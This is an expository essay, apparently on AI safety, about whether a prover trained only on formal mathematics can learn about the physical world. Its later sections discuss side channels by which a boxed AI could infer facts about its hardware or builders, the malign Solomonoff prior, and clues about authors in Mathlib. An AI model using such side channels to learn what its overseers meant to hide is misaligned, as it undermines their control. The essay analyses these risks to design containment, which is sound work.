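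For n steps, the same method takes 5n² clauses, so a thousand steps take five million, which programs for propositional logic can often handle. Engineers check chip circuits in much the same way. Propositional logic can't express a run with no time limit, because any finite set of clauses covers a fixed number of cells and steps.

That limit matters for Rule 110 because Cook gives a procedure that converts any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row for the automaton. The row has a central section with a repeating pattern on each side, and the sequence 01101001101000 will appear in some later row if and only if the Turing machine halts. So no algorithm can always predict whether the sequence will appear, even though five clauses per cell describe each step of the automaton completely.

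### Theories in which a program can settle every question

Some parts of mathematics are decidable, meaning that a program can work out whether any given sentence in their language is true. They might seem too weak to describe much.

Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger introduced in 1929, has whole numbers and addition but no multiplication of one variable by another. It can describe some physical processes. If one warning light flashes after 1, 7, 13 seconds and so on, and another after 4, 14, 24 seconds and so on, they will flash together only if there are whole numbers x and y with 6x + 1 = 10y + 4, where 6x is short for x + x + x + x + x + x. The left side is odd and the right side is even, so they never will. Propositional logic could not express this fact, because it is about a process that goes on forever. But Presburger arithmetic cannot define the set of distances a falling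 stone has dropped after each whole second. The stone drops about 5t² metres in t seconds, so the gaps between the distances 5, 20, 45, 80 and so on keep growing, whereas in any set of whole numbers that Presburger arithmetic can define, the gaps eventually repeat or the set ends.

The theory of real closed fields has the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Falling stones cause no difficulty here, and neither do braking trains. Suppose that a train moving at speed v brakes at a constant rate b, with a distance d left before a signal. It will stop in time if

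vt − ½bt² ≤ d for every t ≥ 0 with bt ≤ v.

Alfred Tarski found a method that removes "for every" and "there is" from any sentence of this theory. For the train, it gives v² ≤ 2bd, which does not contain t. At 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the train needs 450 metres to stop. Engineers use methods derived from Tarski's to prove that the controllers of trains, aircraft and robots keep them apart at every moment of a manoeuvre.

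The real numbers are decidable even though they include the whole numbers, which are not, because the language of real closed fields has no way to pick out the whole numbers. Without them, its formulas can't count the steps of a program, so they can't encode programs. Adding the sine function would make the theory undecidable, since sin πx is zero exactly when x is a whole number.

Tarski also wrote axioms for Euclid's geometry, a theory that describes only space. The axioms mention only points and two relations between them: a point lies between two others, or two points are as far apart as another two. With coordinates, a sentence about points becomes a sentence about real numbers, so this theory is also decidable.

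### How much mathematics does physics need?

Lean's axioms are far stronger than those of arithmetic. They allow infinite sets, the set of all subsets of an infinite set, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. If physics depended on such sets, one could remove physics from a formal library by weakening the axioms.

The logician Solomon Feferman collected evidence that it does not. He designed a system called W, after Hermann Weyl, who had rebuilt much of calculus on modest assumptions in 1918. W starts from the whole numbers and can define real numbers, functions of real numbers and spaces of such functions. Yet Feferman and Gerhard Jäger proved that W is conservative over Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for addition, multiplication and induction on the whole numbers. This means that Peano arithmetic can already prove any statement about whole numbers that W proves.

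Feferman (1997), in *Scientifically applicable mathematics in weak systems*, conjectured that W is enough for all or almost all of the mathematics scientists use. He had tested this by working through standard textbook material as far as the spectral theory of bounded operators on Hilbert space. His work on unbounded operators, which quantum mechanics needs for position and momentum, was still preliminary in 1997, but he later obtained the main results for them too. The evidence is a set of worked cases, many in unpublished notes, and no proof could establish what mathematics physicists will want in future.

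Feferman knew of two possible exceptions. One came from a 1972 book on systems with infinitely many moving parts, which uses Hilbert spaces so large that no countable list of points comes close to all the others. Feferman saw no way for W to handle these spaces. The other was a 1989 theory of quantum mechanics by Itamar Pitowsky, which uses sets of real numbers that have no well-defined length. W cannot prove that such sets exist. Feferman replied that both proposals were controversial, and an applied mathematician he consulted could think of no compelling physical situation that required either. This reply supports "almost all" reasonably well, but is weaker support for "all".

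Feferman's interest was philosophical. W. V. Quine and Putnam had argued that we should believe in mathematical objects because our best scientific theories cannot do without them. In *Why a Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, Feferman (1993) replied that science needs so little mathematics that this argument supports very little of set theory. He later added that the argument gives no reason to think the real numbers are somehow part of the world. Davis (1998), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics*, was not persuaded by this last claim. In his view, the result shows that the analysis used in science yields no new theorems about whole numbers, but the theorems of W are still about real numbers.

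Davis's point seems right, and it makes W a bigger problem for anyone who wants a library without physics. Reducing Lean's axioms to the strength of W would remove a great deal of set theory, but Fourier's heat equation would remain in nearly its usual form. Reducing them further, to Peano arithmetic, would make it impossible to refer directly to temperature as a function of position, but whole numbers could still encode a program that calculates the temperatures to any chosen accuracy.

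| System | A process it can describe | Decidable? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | a thousand steps of Rule 110 | yes | runs with no time limit |
| Presburger arithmetic | two lights flashing at regular intervals for ever | yes | multiplying one variable by another |
| Real closed fields, Tarski's geometry | a train braking before a signal | yes | counting an unlimited number of steps |
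| Peano arithmetic | the run of any program | no | direct statements about real numbers and functions in general |
| Feferman's W | heat spreading through a bar | no | sets without a length, and probably the largest Hilbert spaces |

The best candidates for mathematics that describes nothing physical are therefore theorems about sets much larger than the set of real numbers. Limiting a prover to these theorems is impractical, because the set theories that prove them also contain arithmetic, which can describe every program.

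### Which rule runs the lamps?

We can learn little about the physical world from what a formal language can express. For example, Tarski's axioms for Euclidean geometry are complete, meaning that they prove or refute every sentence in their language, which describes betweenness and equal distances. But we can't determine from any of these sentences whether physical space fits the axioms, and it departs slightly from Euclid's geometry near heavy bodies such as the Sun.

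Rule 110 is one of 256 rules that determine a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The three cells can be in eight combinations of states, and each rule assigns 0 or 1 to every combination, which gives 2⁸ rules. Propositional logic describes all of them. Suppose a row of lamps follows one of these rules. To find out which, an observer has to see what happens to each of the eight combinations. A single step can be enough. For example, the row 0001011100 contains every combination once, so if its eight inner lamps change to 01111010, the rule is 110. As with the two laws for orbits, the observer could not derive those eight digits from any theorem about the rules.

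## Can facts about the actual world be deduced from axioms?

One look at the lamps can eliminate 255 of the 256 rules, while a proof about the rules eliminates none. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) used this difference to define the information in a statement as the set of possible situations it excludes.

Their running example is a census of a village with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each is male or female, and young or old. That gives four options per person and 4³ = 64 possible results. "a is female" excludes half of them, and "a is young and male, and b is young and female" excludes all but 4. If all 64 results are equally likely, the information in a statement is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the statement is true. "a is female" then carries 1 bit and the longer statement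 carries 4. "a is male or female" is true in all 64 cases, so p is 1 and the statement carries no information.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel held that 17 × 19 = 323 carries no semantic information, since it is true in every possible situation. D'Agostino (2013) explains in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* that a valid deduction can never exclude more possible worlds than its premises do, because in any world where the conclusion is false, at least one premise is also false. So if the axioms exclude no possible world, neither does any theorem, however long its proof.

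This result is odd if information means what a person learns. Carnap and Bar-Hillel admitted that, in another good sense of the word, 17 × 19 = 323 might be quite informative to somebody. Their measure suits an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka describes what everyone else gains from inference. It isn't always clear from a statement which possibilities it excludes, and some that seem open are only apparent and have to be eliminated by inference. Surface information counts these apparent possibilities, while depth information ignores them.

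Suppose a builder tells you that a rectangular courtyard has 323 square paving stones, in more than one row and more than one column. The sides must be 17 and 19 stones long, because 17 × 19 is the only way to write 323 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. You have learned something about a real courtyard by arithmetic. But the arithmetic only ruled out courtyards that could never have existed, such as one with 323 stones in 13 equal rows. Everything that distinguishes this courtyard from other possible ones came from the builder.

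Researchers disagree about how to measure the gain. Hintikka's measure works for only some kinds of deduction, and D'Agostino prefers to grade deductions by how deeply they nest temporary assumptions. On either account, a prover that has worked through a formal library has something of value. It still needs the builder's report, though it would get more out of that report than we would.

### Three pears and two pears

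Carnap and Bar-Hillel treated arithmetic as part of logic. Set theory is harder to treat that way, since its axioms include the claim that an infinite set exists, and no law of logic requires anything to be infinite. One reply is to make the axioms a condition of the theorem. "If these axioms hold, then so does this theorem" is a truth of logic and excludes no possibility. But someone who believes the axioms outright could add them to a theory of physics and might get new predictions from the combination.

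In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that facts about the actual world can never be deduced from mathematical axioms. The mailing-list post *more on conservative extension results* summarises his claim as saying that adding mathematics to a physical theory yields no new strictly physical consequences. The mathematics is then conservative over the physical theory, just as Feferman's W is conservative over Peano arithmetic.

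For example, suppose that one bowl holds exactly three pears, another holds exactly two, and no pear is in both. We conclude that there are five pears because 3 + 2 = 5. We can use logic to reach the same conclusion without numbers, by naming each pear and checking that no two names belong to the same pear. Arithmetic makes the argument shorter, especially when there are thousands of pears. Field tried to show that numbers are also dispensable in Newton's theory of gravity, which he rewrote in terms of relations between points of space and time, much as Tarski had done for Euclid's geometry. Field thought that mathematical objects do not exist, but that mathematics is still useful because it is conservative.

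Stewart Shapiro objected in 1983 that Field's own theory is a counterexample. The theory describes infinitely many points, and a row of evenly spaced points can represent the whole numbers. The theory can therefore express a coded statement of its own consistency in terms of points alone. *Geometry, arithmetic and nominalism* explains that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but set theory can. Adding set theory therefore yields a new theorem about points of space.

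Field's theory has a rule that for any condition one can state, there is a region made up of exactly the points that meet it. Shapiro's proof works if those conditions may mention sets. Field answers in *conservative extensions of nominalistic theories* that if they may not, the extension is conservative after all. This restriction slightly weakens the theorems that connect points with numbers.

Field's programme may depend on which side of the dispute is right, but a prover that knows only formal mathematics is ignorant of the physical world either way. Both sides start from a physical theory in which space contains infinitely many points, and set theory cannot establish that about physical space. Even the disputed theorem would show only that no arrangement of points encodes a contradiction, which has no bearing on the Sun or the mass of the electron.

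### Zero bits in, zero bits out

A prover is a network trained on data, and its weights might capture something in the data that no single theorem states. Information theory can address this possibility because its results hold for any procedure that turns data into weights.

Let W be the actual world, which could be any of many possible ones, and let D be the training data. The mutual information between them is the number of bits that learning one tells you, on average, about the other:

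I(W; D) = Σ p(w, d) log₂ [ p(w, d) / (p(w) p(d)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a possible world w and a possible data set d. For the lamps, let W be one of the 256 rules, all equally likely, and let D be the result for one of the eight combinations. Each rule fixes the result, so each matching pair has p(w, d) = 1/256. In the denominator, p(w) is 1/256 and p(d) is 1/2. The fraction is therefore 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the observation provides one of the eight bits needed to identify the rule.

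If D is instead a list of theorems that someone chose without regard to the lamps, W and D are independent, so p(w, d) = p(w) p(d) for every pair. Every fraction is then 1, every logarithm is 0, and I(W; D) = 0.

Now let θ be the trained weights, and suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same data always give the same weights. We can split what D and θ together reveal about the world in two ways:

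I(W; D, θ) = I(W; D) + I(W; θ | D)

I(W; D, θ) = I(W; θ) + I(W; D | θ)

The vertical bar means "given". Anyone who has the data can work out the weights, so the weights add nothing and I(W; θ | D) is 0. The last term, I(W; D | θ), is what the data would add for someone who has only the weights, and mutual information is never negative. Setting the two right-hand sides equal therefore gives

I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; D)

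This is the data-processing inequality. If the data are independent of the world, the right side is 0, so the left side is too. A larger network or longer training doesn't change this. Nor does a more capable prover, because its later reasoning is also a computation on θ. If the data do leak information about the world, θ can carry no more of it than D does, so if D carries 100 bits, θ carries at most 100.

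Real training also uses random numbers, to set the initial weights and to shuffle the examples. Call them R. If R is independent of the world and the data taken together, then

p(w, d, r) = p(w, d) p(r) = p(w) p(d) p(r)

so the pair (D, R) is independent of W, and the same argument applies with the pair in place of D. It would not be enough for D and R each to be independent of W. Suppose W is a single bit and R is a coin toss. Let D be 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Neither D nor R alone reveals anything about W, but together they determine it. A seed drawn after someone has fixed the data, by a process unconnected with either the data or the world, avoids this trap.

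D has to include everything that shapes the weights, including the design of the network and the decision about when to stop training. The checker's verdicts are not a problem as long as they depend only on the proofs submitted. A limit on the number of steps would meet this condition, but a time limit in seconds would not, because a slow computer would run out of time on more proofs than a fast one.

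Zero mutual information also doesn't prevent a lucky guess. A prover that happened to favour inverse-square laws would be nearly right about gravity in our universe, but it would favour them just as strongly in a universe where gravity grew stronger with distance.

### Octopuses with different atoms

David Dalrymple (2022), in *Side-channels*, proposed a practical test for independence, which is to ask whether an AI's training inputs would be just as likely in a certain alternate universe. In that universe, octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI, and atoms obey Niels Bohr's early model, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits. Dalrymple argues that if the inputs pass, a specialised AI cannot learn particular facts about human psychology, viruses or biochemistry. Strictly, independence requires the inputs to be equally likely in every possible world, so passing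 the test for one very strange world is good evidence of independence but not proof.

Dalrymple gives self-play in Go as a clean case, as in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. People chose the rules, just as people choose axioms and theorems, and such choices can carry information about whoever made them. But once the rules are fixed, a million games of self-play reveal nothing more about the players' universe. A simulator of Newtonian mechanics with randomly shaped objects is less clean, and would be more useful to engineers and somewhat riskier, while text scraped from the web is not clean at all.

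The derivation depends on training being deterministic as well as on the inputs. Dalrymple would therefore run the program on error-correcting memory, with no clock, network access or source of true randomness. These precautions do more to stop information from entering than from leaving. Someone nearby can learn a good deal from the heat, sound and radio waves a computer gives off, but the program has no microphone to pick up its surroundings. If the computer works correctly, a mathematical function gives the same result wherever it is computed.

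Dalrymple notes one exception. In a world without computers there would be no prover, so the probabilities in the derivation all assume that somebody built one. A prover that reasoned about this could conclude that whoever runs it has at least a certain amount of computing power. Dalrymple isn't sure of even that, since the machine might be using shortcuts that the prover has no information about.

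Some readers of the post doubted that a computation's result could be kept free of information about the computer, and one objected that rounding can reveal it. Computers store most numbers to a fixed length, so the order of a calculation can affect the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer works from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. It comes to 101 if the computer adds the small numbers first. The last digits of a long sum can therefore show how a machine divided up the work. Dalrymple replied that binary numbers and this way of storing them are natural enough for many other civilisations to adopt, and guessed that at least 10% of alien computers would share one of the more obscure details. The critic answered that every such detail still reveals a few bits, and that they add up. The critic has a point, since a feature that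 one computer in ten shares reveals log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a dozen independent ones would reveal 40. But those bits would be about computers and would contain very little information about virology.

Other readers pointed to hardware faults. Cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in memory, and processors have undiscovered design errors. Dalrymple cited a study of large computing clusters that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took one to three million device-hours by Dalrymple's estimate, so the expected number of faults is between 0.0002 and 0.06. For a run a hundred times as long, the expected number is between 0.02 and 6, so the rarity of faults is a weaker answer for the largest models. A better answer is that these stray bits are random and contain nothing useful about life on Earth.

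The hardest objection to dismiss is that a program might find some irregularity in the hardware that works as a clock, which would let it measure things its designers meant to hide. Dalrymple pointed out that engineers already know how to enforce determinism, since every computer on a blockchain must get the same result from the same program. Dalrymple argued that the same is possible for AI training with some extra effort, but conceded that no engineering is entirely free of faults. The theorem is therefore about an ideal computer, which a real one can closely approximate but never fully match.

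### Three frames of a falling apple

Many people suspect that a sufficiently intelligent system could overcome these limits. The best-known source of that intuition is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, one per second, and send humanity 4,194,304 bits over a month and a half. The bits form a picture of a world with more dimensions than ours. Ten years later, a second picture shows that things there move, and a third gives their accelerations. Humanity, which is much more intelligent in the story than it is now, works out the physics of that world and then the psychology of its inhabitants, who are not very intelligent. It takes over their world before they notice anything.

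Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) accepts that a few frames of video would reveal a lot, including that objects exist in three dimensions and speed up as they fall, but argues that they would not reveal that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. In the video, the apples fall side by side with no visible attraction. To explain their fall by Newton's law, the observer must suppose an unseen object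 some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

titotal had also played a trick on the reader. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the article were computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody could have deduced the true law from them, since no such law had produced them.

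Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having a hypothesis. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give these theories a high probability, and the article is convincing against that claim. Yudkowsky's weaker claim, that general relativity would be somewhere on the list of hypotheses, is much easier to believe. A commenter defended it by arguing that Einstein's equations might be as simple as Newton's to a mind that knew enough mathematics.

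Both assume that there are frames to look at. Yudkowsky explicitly states the limits that the previous derivation followed. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. His aliens lost because they had sent millions of bits that were correlated with their world. A formal-only prover receives no such bits if its data are truly independent of the world.

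### A list of every universe

The prover could write down hypotheses without frames by listing every computer program in order of length and running them all side by side. If our universe is computable, its laws are on the list, and with enough time the prover would simulate the Earth. But the prover couldn't tell from the list alone which program describes our universe, just as you couldn't pick out your doctor's number from a list of all possible telephone numbers.

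The amount of missing information depends on the length of the shortest program for our laws of physics. Suppose it is K bits long. There are 2ᴷ strings of that length, and each yes-or-no observation at best halves the number of candidates, so singling out one takes at least K observations. For the lamps, K is 8. If the laws of physics fit into a kilobyte, K is about 8,000, and a single webcam frame contains far more bits than that. In principle, then, a small amount of data could be enough for a prover to learn physics, though titotal warns that most of the bits in real pictures are redundant. Increasing the resolution of a photograph taken with the lens cap on, for example, doesn't make it more informative.

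The prover still could not deduce its location from the laws. If the universe they describe contains 10²⁴ stars, picking out one star takes another 80 bits, and picking out a planet and a computer takes more. This is the problem of self-location, of knowing which of the things one can describe is oneself, or which possible world one is in.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and that our universe is one of them. If he is right, a prover can find out what exists by deduction alone. Proving that some structure contains planets, for example, would prove that planets exist. But a fact such as the mass of the electron would then be a fact about which structure we live in, and a prover could not deduce that, because the theorems are the same whichever structure we live in. Tegmark's proposal is also a philosophical claim that does not follow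 from the axioms of set theory, so a prover would have to assume it.

### A bet on simple worlds

Rather than treating all the programs on the list alike, a prover might expect the simpler ones to be right. That expectation would be a prior, meaning an assignment of probabilities before any evidence comes in. Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious one in 1964. Feed a universal computer with coin tosses as its program, and let the probability of a string x be the chance that the output starts with x:

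M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make the computer print x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. An input of 20 bits adds about one millionth to the sum, and each extra bit halves the contribution. Given enough data, a predictor that uses this prior learns any pattern a computer can produce.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives several reasons for caution about Solomonoff induction, which seems to let us form opinions about the world without observing it. One is that it cannot be computed. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A simple program generates this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. A real prover could use only an approximation, which would fail on some patterns.

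Another reason is that the probabilities depend on the choice of universal computer. A law that takes ten bits to write in one programming language may take ten thousand in another. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors assign to a particular string can be anything. One could even design a computer on which the laws of our universe are a single short instruction, but only if one already knew the laws. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes the usual defence, that different versions of the prior converge as more data arrive. This defence doesn't apply to a formal-only prover, which receives no data about the world.

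So the prior would let the prover assign probabilities to claims about the actual world, but would give it no information about that world. The prover would assign the same probabilities in the octopuses' universe, where some of them would be wrong.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior might lead a system to beliefs about who is running it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them. Its members could discover that their physics is simple and realise that events in their universe therefore influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. They could then make some easily read part of their universe match what such a user has observed so far. After predicting correctly for a long time, they would change the output when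 the user had an important decision to make.

Xu estimates how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that John Conway invented. He allows about 4 bytes for its rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to life and 2 for a way of reading the output. To be safe, he puts the total for a universe with intelligent life between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He estimates that describing the user's situation in enough detail to influence one particular decision takes at least a million bytes, so the bytes needed for the extra universe hardly matter. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, since nobody has seen a pattern evolve intelligence.

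Critics have questioned several steps of the argument. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable universe could not work out what it predicts. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, doesn't think the argument is obviously flawed, but notes that it requires the other universe to be simple, evolve life fairly early and have computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

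Wyeth also makes clear how much of the argument depends on self-location. A complete hypothesis needs the laws of a universe, its starting conditions and a pointer to the place in it where the observations occur. The pointer can take a lot of information to specify, since under the prior the observations might come from inside a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers can specify part of the pointer with little information, because they would never simulate the inside of a star for its own sake. This advantage might make them a more likely source of the observations than an ordinary universe.

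A formal-only prover could follow all of this as mathematics, but applying it to itself would be harder. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a civilisation that spreads through its universe and does a great deal of fundamental physics before it discovers that the universe's laws would fit on a Turing machine with perhaps 22 states. The prover has done no physics and has seen only theorems. If these are independent of the world, simulators in the Game of Life would be as likely to show them to the prover as engineers on Earth would, so the prover would give the simulators the same odds after the last theorem as it did at the start.

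## What does the choice of definitions and theorems reveal about its authors?

Which theorems a real library contains depends on the world, because people chose them. Mathlib contains the school rule that 9 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of the number's decimal digits. The rule is true in every possible world, but authors who did not write numbers in base ten would have little reason to include it. Selection information is what the choice of axioms, definitions and theorems reveals about the people who chose them.

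A feature of a library is a clue if it is more likely in one world than in another. A reader can update on a clue with this rule:

odds after = odds before × p(clue | A) / p(clue | B)

Suppose worlds A and B are equally likely at first, and a certain theorem would appear in 60% of libraries written in A and 30% of those written in B. Finding the theorem moves the odds on A from 1:1 to 2:1. If the clues are independent within each world, a second clue of the same strength moves the odds to 4:1, and ten such clues in total move them to 2¹⁰:1, or 1024:1.

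Most real clues are much weaker. If a theorem appears in 50.5% of libraries from A and 50% of libraries from B, finding it raises the odds of A by 1%, and not finding it lowers them by 1%. If A is the actual world, a reader needs about 140,000 such clues, on average, to reach odds of 1024:1. Mathlib has more than 400,000 theorems and definitions, so it is large enough to supply them.

But those clues would have to be independent, and most real ones are not. Besides the rule for 9, Mathlib has decimal rules for 3 and 11 and a proof that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15. All of these come from the habit of writing numbers in base ten. Once a reader has inferred that habit from one of them, the others add almost no evidence, so multiplying their ratios together would make the reader far too confident.

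A reader also needs hypotheses about possible authors to interpret any clue. The octopus-like builders in Dalrymple's alternate-universe test might count on their eight arms and write numbers in base eight. Their digit-sum rule would be for 7, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7, just as 10 does on division by 9. The rule for 9 is therefore evidence that the authors had ten fingers rather than eight arms, but only for a reader who has considered that authors might have bodies and count on them. A prover without those ideas learns only that the authors favored the number ten. It could still form vaguer hypotheses by treating the author as an unknown program that prints theorems. It might conclude that this program has a limited memory and reuses its own results, which is true of people and of almost any other author.

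### Birthdays on Mars

Mathlib's text contains the plainest clues about its authors. Nearly every file opens with a copyright notice that gives a year and the authors' names, and comments explain what the definitions are for. The names of Cauchy, Hilbert and Noether appear in theorem names. The folders follow the traditional divisions of mathematics, such as algebra, analysis and topology.

Some theorems come from human life. Mathlib's archive, a companion collection of worked problems, includes the fact that among 23 people there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday. In Lean this becomes a statement about counting: fewer than half of the ways to put 23 objects into 365 places give every object its own place. The statement no longer mentions birthdays, but it still uses 365, the number of whole days in the Earth's year. On Mars, where a year lasts about 669 local days, the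 theorem would be about 31 people. The archive also has a problem from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad about whole numbers from 1 to 1981. Setters of such problems like to use the current year, so the numbers in a collection of them roughly indicate when the problems were set.

The way theorems depend on each other also offers clues about who wrote them. Mathematicians write some operations as addition and others as multiplication, even when both obey the same rules. Lean needs a separate theorem for each notation, so a program copies many theorems about multiplication into versions about addition, as Li and colleagues explain in their study of Mathlib's network. Authors who used a single notation would not need these duplicates.

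How often proofs reuse a lemma reveals only a limited amount about mathematicians, because the raw counts largely reflect the design of the Lean language, which inserts 74.2% of all the links automatically. Li and colleagues found that the second most cited item in Mathlib, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic of number theory, is not in the top 100.

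The depth of a library is another possible clue to who wrote it. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured how long Mathlib's entries become when defined terms are replaced by their definitions until none remain. Each further layer of definitions roughly doubles the expanded length, while the entries as written stay about equally long at every depth. The longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Nobody could work with an entry that long, so the authors must have relied on nested definitions, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even agents a billion times faster than people would need them. If so, nesting is about as likely with any author, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The size of each step may be more informative. Li and colleagues attribute the limited number of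 premises in a single proof to the limits of human thought, and a mind with a larger working memory might well write longer proofs with fewer intermediate lemmas.

Proof style also differs between fields, because mathematicians in each field have their favourite tactics. The order of development varies too. Atiyah's jellyfish, for example, might have reached whole numbers only after a long treatment of heat.

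In *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay about building AI systems that do not model people, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that even tasks that seem independent of people carry a little information about the motives behind them. They add that abstract puzzles contain information about their designers, and they expect more of it in puzzles tuned to encode problems people care about. The birthday theorem fits this description, and so would a request to verify the brakes of a particular train. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate how much information there is or assess whether a given system could use it. Both depend on what one does to the library first.

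### Renaming the symbols

The simplest remedy is to replace every name with a random string, using the same string each time. The definition of the counting numbers might then look like this:

```
inductive Q7 where
  | kx : Q7
  | bol (z : Q7) : Q7
```

Renaming removes Cauchy, Hilbert and the word "birthday", but it hides little of the mathematics. One of the two ways to make a `Q7` takes no input and the other takes an existing `Q7`, so `kx` must be zero and `bol` must be the successor. The number 365 is still `bol` applied 365 times to `kx`. The twins, the nesting and the pattern of citations also survive, because they do not depend on names.

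Research on language suggests that a system could sometimes go further and use structure alone to recover what the names had meant outside mathematics. Suppose that a model of English places "dog" and "cat" 2 units apart, "cat" and "car" 7 apart, and "dog" and "car" 8 apart. A model of an unknown language has three words, X, Y and Z, with X and Y 2 apart, Y and Z 7 apart, and X and Z 8 apart. The only pairing that preserves all the distances matches X with "dog", Y with "cat" and Z with "car". In 2018, Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues applied this idea to whole vocabularies in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. They learned to map the word vectors of one language onto those of another without a dictionary or any translated sentences.

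In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that such matches will become easier. According to the hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption according to a language model, then counted how many pictures on the first list had their captions on the second.

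Recent work has weakened the case that vision and language models come to represent the world in the same way. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of model shared 13.5% of nearest neighbours among the original 1,024 items, but only 0.8% when they could choose from 15 million. The vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The models agree about broad categories but not about details. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity scores with those from randomly shuffled data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this comparison, the apparent growth of overall similarity with model size largely disappeared, while agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and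 colleagues suspect that this remaining agreement is also coarse, since it comes from small collections in which even the nearest neighbours are not very close.

Matching works much better between models that learn from the same kind of data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between the embeddings of two text models, using a million passages for one model and a different million for the other. For pairs of models that had learned only from text, the translator picked the right match out of 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. When one of the models was CLIP, which also learned from pictures, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, cutting the sample from one of the models to 10,000 passages reduced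 accuracy from 92% to 1%.

All of these methods require a second body of data about the same world. Jha and colleagues assume that an attacker can run another text model at will and knows, for example, that the hidden documents are in English. A boxed prover has neither the second model nor this kind of knowledge. It could match a renamed Mathlib with another mathematical library, but this would only show which theorems the two have in common, and the prover would still need data about planets to connect 365 with a planet.

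### Provers that meet unfamiliar names

Renaming would be a poor remedy if provers needed the original names to prove theorems. Lixing Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from scratch. Five language models tried 68 of its problems with the original names and with increasingly scrambled ones, five times at each level. All five were slower with scrambled names. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also solved significantly fewer problems, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did not. Slightly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than completely random ones, perhaps because half-familiar words mislead.

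The five models' outputs contained no mention of ordinary arithmetic and no attempt to translate the strings back, even though the models had been trained on plenty of arithmetic. This is only weak evidence that they failed to recognise the arithmetic, because a model can use information without writing it down. The models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. But the results suggest that a capable prover can work without meaningful names, so renaming may have little effect on its performance.

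Changing definitions hurts provers' performance more than renaming does. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which defines many standard concepts in its own way, and wrote an equivalent of each using Mathlib's definitions. Specialised provers solved about 26 percentage points fewer of Tao's versions on average. The best of them, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, solved 109 of the Mathlib versions and 74 of Tao's. Some of the drop may come from the extra definitions in the prompt. Even so, a mathematical idea can have several equivalent definitions, and the choice among them remains a clue about the author after renaming.

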